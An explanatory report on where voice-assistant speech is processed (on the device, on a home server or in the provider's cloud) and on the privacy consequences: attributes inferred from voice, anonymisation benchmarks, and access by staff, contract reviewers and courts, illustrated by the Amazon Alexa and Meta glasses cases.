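# Where voice assistants process speech: the device, the user's own server or the provider's cloud, and what this means for privacy

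## What happens to a spoken request, and where can each step run?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, defines a voice assistant in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) as software that offers spoken dialogue with a user in natural language. The software is distinct from the device that houses it, so a smart speaker, a phone, a watch and a car can all have the same assistant. Many assistants now use a large language model (LLM) to interpret the request and compose the answer. XR headsets, which are worn on the head for virtual, augmented or mixed reality, are among the newer devices to offer these assistants, and speaking spares the wearer from having to type.

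A voice assistant can process a spoken request on the device itself, on a computer that the user runs, or in the provider's data centre. Bozkir and Kasneci (2025), in *Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents*, surveyed 1,036 people in Germany, each of whom imagined a headset that did its computing in one of these three places. A single request can also be split between them, because processing speech involves a chain of separate jobs, each of which can run in a different place.

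### From microphone to log

Suppose someone wearing a headset says the wake word (the phrase a device listens for before handling a request) and then "remind me to ring the clinic about my test results".

In the standby state that the EDPB describes, the microphone is already on, and the device holds a few seconds of sound in a buffer, compares it with the wake word and sends nothing out. The comparison yields a confidence score, and the assistant wakes when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold makes the assistant less likely to ignore its user but more likely to wake to sound from the television. Providers that process speech remotely very often set a low threshold on the device and run a stricter second check on their servers, so the audio from a false alarm has already left the house when the second check rejects it. The usual assurance that nothing leaves before the wake word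 therefore means only that nothing leaves before the device's detector fires.

Even the first step, wake-word detection, can run in different places. Home Assistant is open-source software that people run on their own computers to control their homes. Its wake-word detection originally ran on the home server, so the microphones around the house had to stream audio to the server continuously. A later detector, microWakeWord, runs on the microphone device itself, according to Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 8* (2024).

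Speech recognition then turns the recording into text, called the transcript. The request now exists in both forms, and the recording contains information about the speaker that the transcript lacks.

Then software has to interpret the words. In the EDPB's account from 2021, language software extracts an intention (create a reminder) and fills in "slots" (what to remind the user of, and when). An LLM does the same job more flexibly. It takes in the transcript, its instructions and the conversation so far, and returns an answer or an instruction to use a tool. An LLM service may keep no state between requests, in which case the earlier conversation has to be sent again each time. *CyberSelf* (2026) presents a virtual-reality system that works this way. Users talk with an avatar that has their own face and a clone of their voice for emotional support, and the system stores every utterance and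 sends the full conversation with each new turn. If our headset works the same way and the wearer mentioned five minutes ago what the tests were for, that remark is sent again with the reminder request.

To set the reminder, the LLM issues a tool call, a structured instruction that ordinary software carries out, here by writing a calendar entry. If another company runs the calendar, that company receives the entry. The EDPB found that most assistants don't pass the voice recording to outside app developers, but the developers do receive the intention and the slots, which can include health data. A search for the clinic's opening hours would also send a query to a search company.

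Speech synthesis turns the written answer into sound. This step can expose private information even though it handles the assistant's words and not the user's, because the assistant may repeat details of the request. When it confirms a reminder with "I'll remind you tomorrow at nine to ring the clinic about your test results", whoever runs the synthesis engine gets that sentence as text.

The last step is logging. A log entry might record only the time and that a reminder was created, or it might include the recording, the transcript and the answer. According to the EDPB, personal data includes what users supply, what a system observes about them (such as device data and activity logs) and what it derives (such as a profile of their interests).

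Developers can usually choose the engine for each job separately. Home Assistant's *Assist pipelines* documentation lists four stages (wake word, speech to text, intent, text to speech), each with its own engine and output. XR software follows the same pattern. *CUIfy the XR* (2024) offers a package that combines speech recognition, an LLM and speech synthesis to let characters in a virtual scene converse. *Bridging Industrial Expertise and XR with LLM-Powered Conversational Agents* (2025) describes an augmented-reality assistant for industry that can use speech recognition from Microsoft's Azure, Whisper (OpenAI's recognition model) or Siemens, and also offers a choice of suppliers for the synthetic voice. Depending on what the developer picks, one spoken question could pass through the systems of one company or several.

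### When one model takes in the sound directly

*Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) calls the chain described so far a cascaded system. The alternative is an end-to-end or speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio, combining recognition, interpretation and synthesis in one step. It doesn't need a transcript before it can run. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) give the engineering reasons for this approach from their work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: running the stages in series adds delay, and transcription loses tone and pacing.

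In practice a transcript tends to appear anyway. OpenAI sells developers access to such models through its Realtime API, where a separate model can transcribe what the user said. The transcript may arrive before or after the answer, and OpenAI advises developers to treat it as "a rough guide". OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example in which the transcript reads "I had otoo accident" while the speech model correctly replies about an auto accident. A user who reads the written history of such a conversation may therefore be reading text that the speech model never used.

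OpenAI's newer system, GPT-Live, can listen and speak at the same time, but it still produces text. Uberti and Malkani explain that ChatGPT's conversation display and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety infrastructure work with written turns, so a server divides the continuous stream of speech into messages.

In a cascade, a headset can transcribe the request, keep the recording and pass on only the words. Merging the steps into a speech-to-speech model removes that option, so whoever runs the model receives the sound. The model may not use what the sound carries beyond the words. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with cascades that shared the same underlying language model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its cascade, Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently, and current models retained extra features of the voice without using them. Ignoring those features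 does little to protect privacy, since the operator has still received the recording.

Cascades are still used. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide offers developers GPT-Live, a single speech-to-speech model or a chained pipeline, and recommends the pipeline to developers who want to inspect, store or check the text between stages.

### Three locations, one step at a time

*On-device* steps run on the headset, phone, watch or speaker whose microphone picks up the user. The user's *own server* is a computer that the user or their household owns and administers, and to which the device sends speech or text. The *provider cloud* consists of data-centre computers operated by or for the company that supplies the assistant or its language model. In *split processing*, different steps run in different places.

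Each definition applies to a single step, because the steps in one product often run in different places. In *CyberSelf*, the headset captures the voice, an on-site desktop computer transcribes it with Whisper, a cloud service runs the DeepSeek LLM that composes the reply, and the desktop converts the reply to speech. The recording stays local, but the transcribed words, which in this system concern people's insecurities and personal crises, go to the cloud.

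GPT-Live allows the opposite split. In what OpenAI calls client delegation, the voice model runs in OpenAI's cloud, while the reasoning and tools run on any backend the developer operates, using transcripts from OpenAI's system. A hobbyist could run that backend and keep the calendar on a home computer. Either system could then be accurately advertised as running partly on your own hardware, but with GPT-Live, OpenAI would still receive the voice.

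Processing is split when a home server transcribes speech and then sends the text to a cloud LLM. Speech recognition stays on the user's own server, but the language model runs in the cloud, so the LLM company receives the transcript without the recording.

A rented virtual server fits none of the three locations. The user administers it, but a hosting company owns the hardware, so it doesn't count as the user's own server. It isn't the provider's cloud either, since the host supplies neither the assistant nor the model. Leaving it outside the three seems right, because the user has replaced one company with another, and the new one physically controls the machine. People do call such a server their own, so it helps to add the word "rented".

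An employer's server does not count as the employee's own server. The IT department may regard it as its own, but to the employee wearing the headset it is someone else's computer, and the employee may especially not want the employer to hear about medical tests. The EDPB also distinguishes the two roles. Its "owner" is whoever is in charge of a workplace, rental car or holiday flat and provides an assistant there, and its "user" is the person who speaks.

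Some smart glasses send their audio to the wearer's phone. Under a strict reading of the definitions, the phone is the user's own server, because the glasses pick up the sound and the wearer owns the computer that receives it. In terms of who can access the speech, however, this arrangement is much closer to on-device processing, because sending the audio to the phone involves no new person or company, provided the link is secure and no app on the phone forwards the audio. The clearest term for this case is "paired phone".

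Tool calls can undo the privacy benefit of processing speech locally. *Security and privacy in speech technology*, a textbook chapter from Aalto University, uses the example of asking a phone for tomorrow's weather. The phone has to fetch the forecast from a server, so the essential content of the question reaches the cloud wherever the speech was recognised. A headset with a local calendar, by contrast, can handle the clinic reminder without any outside service.

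### What location leaves open

Where speech is processed does not determine how long it is kept. A cloud server can delete a recording as soon as it has transcribed it, and a home computer can keep one for years. The EDPB criticised assistants that by default kept recordings or transcripts for an undefined period and left users to delete them. Home Assistant's *Assist pipeline* documentation describes an optional debugging feature that saves the audio of each voice command in its own folder. If a household forgets to turn it off, recordings of its speech accumulate with no company involved.

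The location of processing is also separate from the recipients, the people or organisations that can get the data. One data centre can serve several recipients. Besides the provider, these may include app developers and subcontractors whose staff listen to recordings to improve the service. A device in the living room can also have more than one recipient. Aalto University's chapter notes that local processing gives no protection against other people who use the same speaker, and a flatmate who asks it to read out the day's reminders may well learn about the clinic.

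*Data exposure* means which parties can actually obtain the speech, the transcript or what someone infers from them, and for how long. Where any one step runs only partly determines this exposure.

*Perceived privacy* is how private or risky users judge a system to be, whatever its actual exposure. *Trust*, in the surveys discussed later, is a user's stated confidence that the system is secure and protects them. Bozkir and Kasneci measured both by asking participants to rate their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The privacy statements covered worries about unauthorised access, exposure of sensitive data and misuse of personal information. The trust statements covered confidence that only legitimate people have access, that the environment is secure and that the system protects the user's anonymity.

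People can misjudge how much of their speech a device exposes because they can't see most of the relevant facts. When Home Assistant's wake-word detection moved onto the device, far less audio had to leave it, but nobody could have seen the change by watching it. People have to judge by other cues, which can mislead them. A chapter from Aalto University gives the hypothetical example of a computer that speaks in an intimate voice while leaking everything its user tells it. Conversely, someone who distrusts all microphones may consider a headset risky even though no speech ever leaves it.

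Even an accurate description may leave people unsure where each step runs. Participants in one group of Bozkir and Kasneci's experiment read: "Suppose that data processing for the speech interaction happens on your own server." The sentence does not mention storage or distinguish between the processing steps. One reader might picture a sealed system at home, and another a home computer that sends requests to ChatGPT. The sentence could describe either, though the two systems differ greatly in how much they expose the user's data.

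The table lists what each location means for each step taken alone. A later step can still send the same content elsewhere.

| Step | Data involved | On-device | Own server | Provider cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake-word detection | A few seconds of sound | Sound stays in the device until the detector fires | Device streams sound to the household's computer | Usually only a second check, after the device's detector has fired |
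| Speech recognition | Recording in, transcript out | Recording stays in the device | Household's computer receives the recording | Provider receives the recording |
| LLM | Transcript and conversation history in, answer or tool call out | Text stays in the device | Household's computer receives the text | Provider receives the text, often with earlier turns |
| Speech-to-speech model (replaces recognition, LLM and synthesis) | Recording in, spoken answer out | Recording stays in the device | Household's computer receives the recording | Provider receives the recording, with or without a transcript |
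| Tool calls | Reminder text, search query | Works for a local calendar or timer | Works for a home calendar or the lights | Provider or outside company receives the query or entry |
| Speech synthesis | Answer text in, sound out | Answer stays in the device | Household's computer receives the answer | Provider receives the answer, which may repeat the request |
| Logging | Anything from a time stamp to the full recording | Anyone with access to the device may find it | Anyone with access to the server may find it | Provider holds it for as long as its retention rules allow |

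## What does a voice recording reveal that a transcript does not?

A recording of the ten-word clinic reminder contains the speaker's voice as well as the words in the transcript. According to Aalto University's textbook chapter, speech can also carry information about the speaker's identity, gender, age, body size, emotional state, tiredness, intoxication, illnesses from flu to Alzheimer's, and membership of ethnic, regional or political groups. A recording of two people also proves that they met, and the way they talk may show that one is the other's boss or partner.

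A recording also captures the surroundings. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) treats background speakers, nearby conversations, locations and acoustic environments as a privacy risk separate from the risks to the main speaker. This probably matters more for a headset than for a smart speaker in a kitchen, since the wearer can take the headset into other people's rooms. A transcript leaves out most of this information, though it may include nearby conversations that the recogniser picks up.

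These clues only threaten privacy if somebody can read them, and software reads some of them far better than others.

### Identity, age, accent and mood

Speaker-verification software scores how alike the voices in two recordings are, and whoever runs it sets the minimum score that counts as a match. If this threshold is too strict, the software misses genuine matches, and if it is too lax, it accepts strangers. The *equal error rate* (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two mistakes are equally common, so 0% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues), which sets the rules for a contest in disguising voices, reports an EER of 3.91% on undisguised English speech as a reference point. The recordings are clean readings from audiobooks, so the error rate on a busy street would probably be higher.

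An error rate near 4% is low enough to tell the members of a household apart, but too high to reliably identify a stranger among thousands of people. At that rate, comparing one recording with 10,000 other people's voices would produce about 390 false matches. An assistant's provider rarely has to do such a search, because the user has usually logged in. The voice recording also lets the provider distinguish the account holder from flatmates and guests, and link recordings that one person made under different accounts.

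Researchers used to train a separate classifier for each of the other attributes. They can now ask an audio language model (an LLM that accepts sound as input) instead. The prompt in *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025) describes the model as the world's foremost audio investigator and asks it to deduce attributes including age, gender, accent and health condition.

*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify traits such as a speaker's gender, age and accent from 22,064 clips. Most of the clips came from public lectures, and the researchers took the correct answers from speakers' official biographies and public records. The nine models it classes as open-source averaged 93% accuracy on gender but only 31% on age, where the best score was 50%. The best score on accent was 54%, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

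The results on income and health are more doubtful. A model called MERaLiON scored 52% on income, the second-best result. But when Wang and colleagues gave it empty audio, its answers followed almost the same pattern, so much of that score probably came from a default answer that happened to fit the data. On health, eight of the nine open-source models scored between 45% and 50%, although they differed widely on most other attributes, which suggests that they shared a default answer rather than detecting health from the voice.

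When the models received transcripts instead of sound, even the best results fell below random guessing, which supports the conclusion that the useful clues were in the voice. This result doesn't show that transcripts are harmless, because refusals to answer were counted as wrong, and earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite found that LLMs can infer personal attributes from text alone.

Some models refuse to infer a speaker's personal attributes. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about weight and 63% of those about gender. Adding an instruction not to infer personal attributes raised the average refusal rate of six other models from 28% to almost 100% for questions about income, but left it below 1% for questions about gender. Refusals may stop a curious customer, but a company that holds the recording can still run a different model on it.

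Mood is easier to detect than age, at least in the laboratory. In *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026), an emotion recogniser scored 71% on undisguised clips, averaged over neutral, sad, angry and happy speech, where guessing would score 25%. The clips came from ten actors and the recogniser was trained on the same collection, so mood is probably harder to detect in everyday speech.

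Rough guesses about a speaker reveal more when combined. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) argues that matching people by profiles of gender, age, accent and profession is a privacy risk in addition to matching their voices. For example, "a woman in her sixties with a Scottish accent" describes many people in Glasgow but perhaps only one in a twelve-person office in Munich.

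### Sending the words and keeping the voice

A common compromise is to convert speech to text locally and send only the transcript to a cloud LLM. *CyberSelf*, a virtual-reality system for emotional support, does this.

Speech synthesis also runs on the local desktop. This is especially valuable because the avatar speaks in the user's own voice, which the software can clone from a clip of only 10 to 15 seconds. If a cloud service did the cloning, its operator could produce speech in that person's voice.

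The table lists what the compromise withholds from the operator of the cloud model and what it still sends.

| Information | Does the cloud model's operator receive it? |
|---|---|
| Voice, with its clues to identity, age, gender and accent | No |
| Tone, sobs and hesitations | No, except where the wording reflects them |
| Background sounds and the acoustics of the room | No, apart from any bystander's words in the transcript |
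| The cloned voice | No |
| The words of each utterance | Yes |
| Earlier turns of the conversation | Yes, again with every request |
| The personal difficulty that the participant wants to discuss | Yes, as guidance for the avatar's part |
| When, how often and for how long someone talks | Yes |
| Account and network address | Yes, those that the desktop uses for its requests |

The account in the last row presumably belongs to the research team, which gives participants some privacy because the operator sees one customer and no names. Someone who set up the same system at home under their own account would not have that protection. The operator's rules determine how long it keeps the text and which of its staff can read it.

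How useful the compromise is depends on what people talk about. In the longer of the two *CyberSelf* studies, participants returned weekly for a month to discuss traits they struggled with, so the most sensitive material was in their words. When someone mostly asks a headset to set timers, the words reveal very little, and keeping the voice recording at home removes most of the exposure.

### Taking names out of the transcript

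If the words are the problem, software can edit them before they leave. Redaction works in four steps:

1. A recogniser turns the speech into text.
2. A detector labels the stretches of text that look like identifiers, such as people's names, email addresses, places, dates, times and family relations.
3. Software deletes each identifier or swaps in a substitute, such as "Anna" for "Maria".
4. The device sends the edited text. If the answer has to contain the real names, the device keeps a private list of the swaps and reverses them when the answer arrives.

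The second step is the weak one because it depends on the first. Kacprzak, Thebaud and Dehak (2026), in *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization*, tested five detectors on spoken commands. They used F1, a score that falls when a detector misses identifiers or flags other words. The detectors scored between 83% and 88% on accurate transcripts, but only between 48% and 55% on the output of the team's own live recogniser.

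That recogniser got 24% of the words wrong, partly because it worked on bursts of no more than 1.3 seconds to keep the delay short. An assistant that waits for the user to finish should make fewer mistakes, so the drop would probably be smaller in most transcript-only systems. Even without recognition errors, on a separate set of synthetic written dialogues, the best detector correctly marked only 59% of the identifiers. It missed, mislabelled or only partly marked the rest. The detector took 6 milliseconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

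Redaction would not protect the reminder "Remind me to ring the clinic about my test results", which contains no name, address or date but reveals that the speaker has had medical tests. If the request were to ring Dr Patel at nine on Tuesday, the detector would flag the doctor's name, which the LLM does not need, and also the day and time, which it may need to set the reminder.

A transcript without names still contains the speaker's turns of phrase. In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how well wording alone identifies people in a large collection of telephone conversations. They paired conversations by the same person on different topics, and conversations by different people on the same topic, so that the topic wouldn't reveal whether the speakers matched. Software that compares writing styles could still match speakers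 from their transcripts after a synthetic voice had replaced the real one, and it improved as it received more utterances. A system that resends the whole conversation with each request, as *CyberSelf* does, provides many utterances to compare. However, someone would need other samples of a person's speech or writing to identify them by their style.

As a defence, Aggazzotti and colleagues propose having an LLM rewrite the transcript, about 16 utterances at a time, with instructions to change the style and replace identifying details with invented ones. After this rewriting, the style-matching software performed at roughly chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model that runs locally, gave nearly as much protection as GPT-5, and using it avoids sending the original text to another company.

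Rewriting a transcript loses some of its meaning. On one measure of similarity, where identical transcripts score 1, GPT-5's rewrites scored 0.74 and Gemma's 0.58. Gemma's score was only slightly better than the roughly 0.5 scored by models too small to follow the instructions. A loose paraphrase may do for a conversation about one's worries, but it could easily spoil a reminder or a search. The protection may also be weaker than it looks, since the researchers assumed an attacker who had no rewritten transcripts to learn from.

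### Disguising the voice before upload

The other filter changes the sound. It is mainly useful with services that require audio, since a service that accepts text can receive the transcript instead.

There are two main ways to replace a speaker's voice. The first transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read out the text. The second, voice conversion, skips the transcript. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system of this kind, in which part of a speech recogniser extracts features that represent what the user is saying. A second model takes those features and a three-second sample of somebody else's voice, and generates audio that continues the sample with the user's words. The features keep some of the user's tone, so the result sounds less flat than text read aloud.

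The VoicePrivacy Challenge tests such systems against an attacker who has genuine recordings of the speakers and a copy of the disguising software. The attacker disguises those recordings in the same way, trains a speaker-verification system on disguised speech and tries to match the voices. A good disguise pushes the attacker's EER towards 50%. The organisers also run a speech recogniser on the disguised audio to count word errors, and an emotion recogniser to measure how well the speaker's emotion can still be detected.

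Tomashenko and colleagues report that only six of the 36 systems submitted to the 2024 contest reached an EER of 40%, and two of those six broke the rules. The strongest, T8-1, transcribed the speech with Whisper and had a synthetic voice read it out. Its EER was very close to 50%, and it kept most of the words but hardly any of the emotion. The emotion recogniser identified almost none of the sad clips.

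Those figures overstated the protection. In a follow-up contest, researchers attacked four of the systems that had reached 40% and three of the organisers' baselines. The best attacks lowered the EER of all seven, and the four systems dropped from the category that starts at 40% to the one that starts at 20%. T8-1 was not among the systems attacked. Its protection has a stronger basis because only text passes from the real voice to the synthetic one.

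The 2026 contest used a stronger attacker, already trained on about 9,000 hours of converted voices. Miao and colleagues report that the best of their four English baselines has an EER of 21%, down from 34% in 2024, though the newer test also compares voices across genders. The weakest baseline, which only shifts the resonances of the voice, scored 4.7%, barely better than no disguise.

Results are worse for other languages. For German, the baseline with the strongest protection reached an EER of 47% but raised the share of misrecognised words from 6% to 31%.

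| System | Method | Attacker's EER (higher is more private) | Word errors | Emotion score (guessing gives 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised speech, 2024 test | None | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| T8-1, 2024 test | Transcribe and read out | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |
| T8-5, 2024 test | Random choice between reading out and conversion | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| T10-2, 2024 test (broke the rules) | Conversion | 40.4% | 3.2% | 61% |
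| Kim and colleagues, 2024 test | Live conversion | 32.3% | 4.3% | 44% |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 test | Live conversion | 18.0% | 4.3% | 44% |
| Kacprzak and colleagues, own test | Live transcribing and reading out | 44–45% | 11.4% | 29% |

The two live systems matter most for a voice assistant because users won't wait for slow offline processing. Kim and colleagues' system adds at least half a second of delay, and its EER falls from 32% to 18% against the stronger attacker. Kacprzak and colleagues' system adds about 0.7 seconds, gets roughly one word in nine wrong and produces speech a third longer than the original. Its privacy figure may overstate how well it protects speakers, because the attacker had apparently trained on speech from the 2024 contest's systems, not from this one.

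An average EER can also hide cases where the disguise is weak. T8-5 picks a method at random for each utterance, with a 40% chance of using a simple voice conversion whose EER alone is typically below 10%. Over ten requests, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one gets this weaker disguise. Tomashenko and colleagues warn that the EER can conceal people who remain easy to recognise. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) applied a different measure to systems from the 2024 contest and found leaks that the EER had missed.

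The contest's goals also differ somewhat from those of someone who talks to an assistant. It rewards systems for preserving emotion because call centres, for example, want to analyse disguised calls. A person who does not want a company to know that they sound depressed may prefer the flat synthetic voice of T8-1. Disguising the voice does not hide the identity of a user who is logged in under their own name, but it does make the recording less useful for recognising or imitating them elsewhere.

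### When the model needs the sound itself

The compromise of passing on only a transcript fails with a speech-to-speech model, because the words never exist separately from the voice and a filter therefore has no transcript to pass on. Wang and colleagues describe how audio language models take in sound. Software slides a short window along the waveform, and an encoder turns the sound in each window into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A waveform of *T* samples, with a window of *N*<sub>w</sub> samples that moves *N*<sub>h</sub> samples at a time, gives (*T* − *N*<sub>w</sub>) / *N*<sub>h</sub> + 1 vectors, after rounding the fraction down. With common settings (a 25-millisecond window that moves 10 milliseconds at a time), one second of speech becomes 98 vectors. The LLM receives these vectors in one sequence with any written instructions and predicts its answer from the whole sequence.

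A user could disguise their voice before sending the recording, but this loses much of the speed and expressiveness that speech-to-speech models are meant to provide. Reading out a transcript in a synthetic voice adds a delay and discards the tone. Voice conversion keeps more of the tone but, so far, also reveals more of the speaker's identity.

Another idea is to run the encoder on the device and send only the vectors, so that the recording never leaves the device. Kim and colleagues measured how much a similar set of features reveals. Their features came from a model trained to recognise words, a task that doesn't require identifying the speaker. A simple classifier still picked the right speaker out of 40 in 29% of cases, compared with 2.5% for guessing, and scored 55% on emotion, compared with 25% for guessing.

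## Who can get at speech processed in a provider's cloud?

A headset encrypts speech before sending it to the provider's cloud, so other people on the same network can't listen to it. That protection ends at the provider's servers, where the software that recognises and interprets the speech needs it in readable form. In an ordinary cloud, the operator can therefore read, copy and share whatever arrives. Some companies are building clouds that are meant to stop even the operator from reading the data.

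### The provider's systems and staff

Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, sends a recording of each request to Amazon's cloud, which transcribes it, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. If Amazon keeps the recording and transcript, any employee with the right permissions can open them.

In May 2023 the US government sued Amazon over its handling of Alexa recordings and transcripts, after a referral from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that Alexa saved these files indefinitely by default, including those of children under 13, more than 800,000 of whom had their own profiles. The FTC argued that Amazon needed a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request. It also said that children's recordings were valuable for training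 because children speak differently from adults.

Until mid-2019, when a user deleted a recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept the transcript and continued using it to improve its products. The text and the play button both disappeared from the user's screen, so the user had good reason to think Amazon had deleted the transcript too.

The complaint also gives a rare figure for internal access. Between August 2018 and September 2019, 30,000 Amazon employees could open Alexa users' recordings, and about half of them had no business need to. The number who actually listened may be far lower.

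Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to a settlement. According to the FTC, the terms included a $25 million penalty, the deletion of children's inactive accounts, and a ban on using voice data to improve products after a customer has asked Amazon to delete it. Amazon defended keeping children's recordings partly by saying that parents could use them to see what their children did with Alexa.

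The main safeguards are narrow staff permissions and short retention. Deletion on request is less dependable, because a large company may hold copies in several places. According to the FTC, Amazon found in February 2018 that it was keeping location data that users had deleted, wrongly recorded the fault as fixed that October, and corrected it only in September 2019. Amazon then kept finding other deletion errors until early 2022.

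### People who review samples

Providers also have people check samples of what the assistant heard and how it responded. Amazon gives the example of a reviewer noticing that Alexa mistook a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston. It says that people review "an extremely small sample" of interactions. The reviewers often work for a contractor, which gives another company access to the samples.

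In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported on contractors in Nairobi who labelled material from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. The workers, employed by Sama, described clips of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments* reports that they reviewed audio as well as footage. Most of the published detail concerns video, so the case is better evidence of who sees recordings from a head-worn device than of how much speech they hear.

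Meta responded that it first filters the images, for example by blurring faces. The workers replied that the filter sometimes fails, according to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*. Regulators in Britain and Kenya began enquiries. Meta then ended its contract with Sama, which made 1,108 people redundant, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Meta said that Sama had not met its standards, which Sama disputed.

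American users sued Meta in March 2026 for advertising the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors. In August their lawyers extended the case to bystanders. No court has ruled on the allegations (Hong, 2026, *‘Feeding the beast’*). Meta rejects them but doesn't deny that people review data. Its spokesperson said that Meta, like many other companies, may review what users share with its AI.

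Meta also promises, in its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), to change the pitch of voice recordings when reviewers listen to them. This may stop a reviewer from recognising a neighbour, but it is unlikely to stop software from identifying the speaker. In the VoicePrivacy tests, a similarly simple method that shifts the resonances of the voice barely hindered automatic matching. Changing the pitch also doesn't remove names spoken in the recording.

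According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This makes it harder for the reviewer to identify the speaker, but it also means the user can no longer delete the reviewed copy, even by erasing their whole history. Google keeps that copy for up to three years.

### Speech that the device records by accident

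Some of the speech in the cloud comes from people who never addressed the assistant. A device may mistake "Alex" for "Alexa", or respond to its wake word on television. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* calls this a "false wake". After a false wake, Amazon's Echo smart speaker streams audio to the company until the second check in the cloud rejects the wake word.

The stream also includes sound from before the wake word. On an Echo this is a fraction of a second, and Google says it can be up to a few seconds with its assistant, Gemini. Someone wearing a headset can also set off an assistant by touch, for example by squeezing a grip on the controller of a Meta Quest.

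In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television programmes, twice, to popular smart speakers to measure how often the speakers activated by mistake. The team reported 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. At that rate, a television that is on for four hours would wake the speaker about four times. On some devices, a tenth of the false activations lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to catch a couple of sentences. Detectors have changed since 2020, and a quiet home would produce fewer errors, so these figures are a rough guide to today's rates.

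Another measure is the share of stored recordings that are accidental. In 2019 a contractor gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS more than 1,000 recordings from Google's earlier assistant. Its journalists judged that 153 of them, roughly one in seven, began without a deliberate command. Google had sent these recordings for review, and accidental ones may be more common among them than among recordings in general.

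Apple and Google have both agreed to pay to end lawsuits over such recordings:

- **Siri.** Apple agreed to pay $95 million. The class in *Lopez v. Apple Inc* covers unintended activations between September 2014 and the end of 2024. Apple also agreed to delete individual recordings from before October 2019, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*, which puts the maximum payment at $20 a device for up to five devices. The court approved the deal in October 2025, and Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement* records that an appeal ended that November.
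- **Google Assistant.** Google agreed to pay $68 million, as Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports. A judge gave preliminary approval in March 2026 and set the final hearing for October 1, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026).

Neither company admitted wrongdoing, so the settlements don't establish what happened to the recordings, but they show that accidental recording was common enough to support claims for very large groups of people.

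Providers treat accidental recordings differently. Meta deletes those from its glasses within 90 days of detecting the mistake, but it can keep any it fails to detect for up to a year, like other requests. Google treats an accidental activation as a normal one if Gemini responds, and it uses transcripts of such recordings to reduce accidental activations. Echo users can prevent recording altogether by pressing a button that cuts power to the microphones.

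### Other companies: model suppliers, app developers and advertisers

The company whose name is on the headset app may not own the language model. A small developer typically sends each request to a model supplier such as OpenAI through an API, the interface that lets one company's software use another's. The user may never have heard of the supplier, which has its own retention rules. OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Some business customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't log the content.

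That agreement became important in 2025, when a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve its users' content. The order also covered people using other companies' apps that ran on OpenAI's API without such an agreement. Somebody talking to a character in a virtual scene could therefore have had their words preserved because of a lawsuit between a newspaper and a company they had no account with. Such an agreement protects users, but the developer has to obtain it, and users can rarely tell whether it exists.

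Developers of add-on apps also receive data. Amazon may send the developer of an Alexa app, called a skill, the transcript of a request but not the recording. Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, may share more. In Amazon's example, you ask a music skill for a holiday playlist, and Alexa may give the skill information about your earlier conversations on snorkelling gear and beaches. To complete a request on a Quest headset, Meta may share images and transcripts with third parties, whose own privacy policies may then apply.

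Advertisers usually don't receive users' speech, though they benefit from it. The provider infers a user's interests from requests and chooses who sees an advertisement. Amazon says that someone who asks Alexa to order paper towels may see advertisements for cleaning products, and it has a setting to stop such targeting. It also gives outside developers an advertising ID for each user, but the ID is different for each developer, so two developers can't simply compare IDs to find shared customers.

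The claim that advertisers exploit accidental recordings has weaker support. The plaintiffs in both the Siri and Google Assistant cases alleged it, but both companies denied wrongdoing and neither case reached a verdict. Providers differ on whether they use deliberate requests for advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its AI, including spoken ones, to personalise advertisements in most countries from that December. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements and promises to tell users if this changes.

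### Courts and police

A provider can only hand over data it has, but a court can order it to start keeping data it would otherwise have deleted.

In their copyright dispute with OpenAI, The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced, and in May 2025 the court required OpenAI to preserve content that users had deleted. The order covered ChatGPT's free, individual paid and Team plans, but not its Enterprise or Edu plans. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days. ChatGPT stores spoken conversations as written messages, so the order presumably covered them too.

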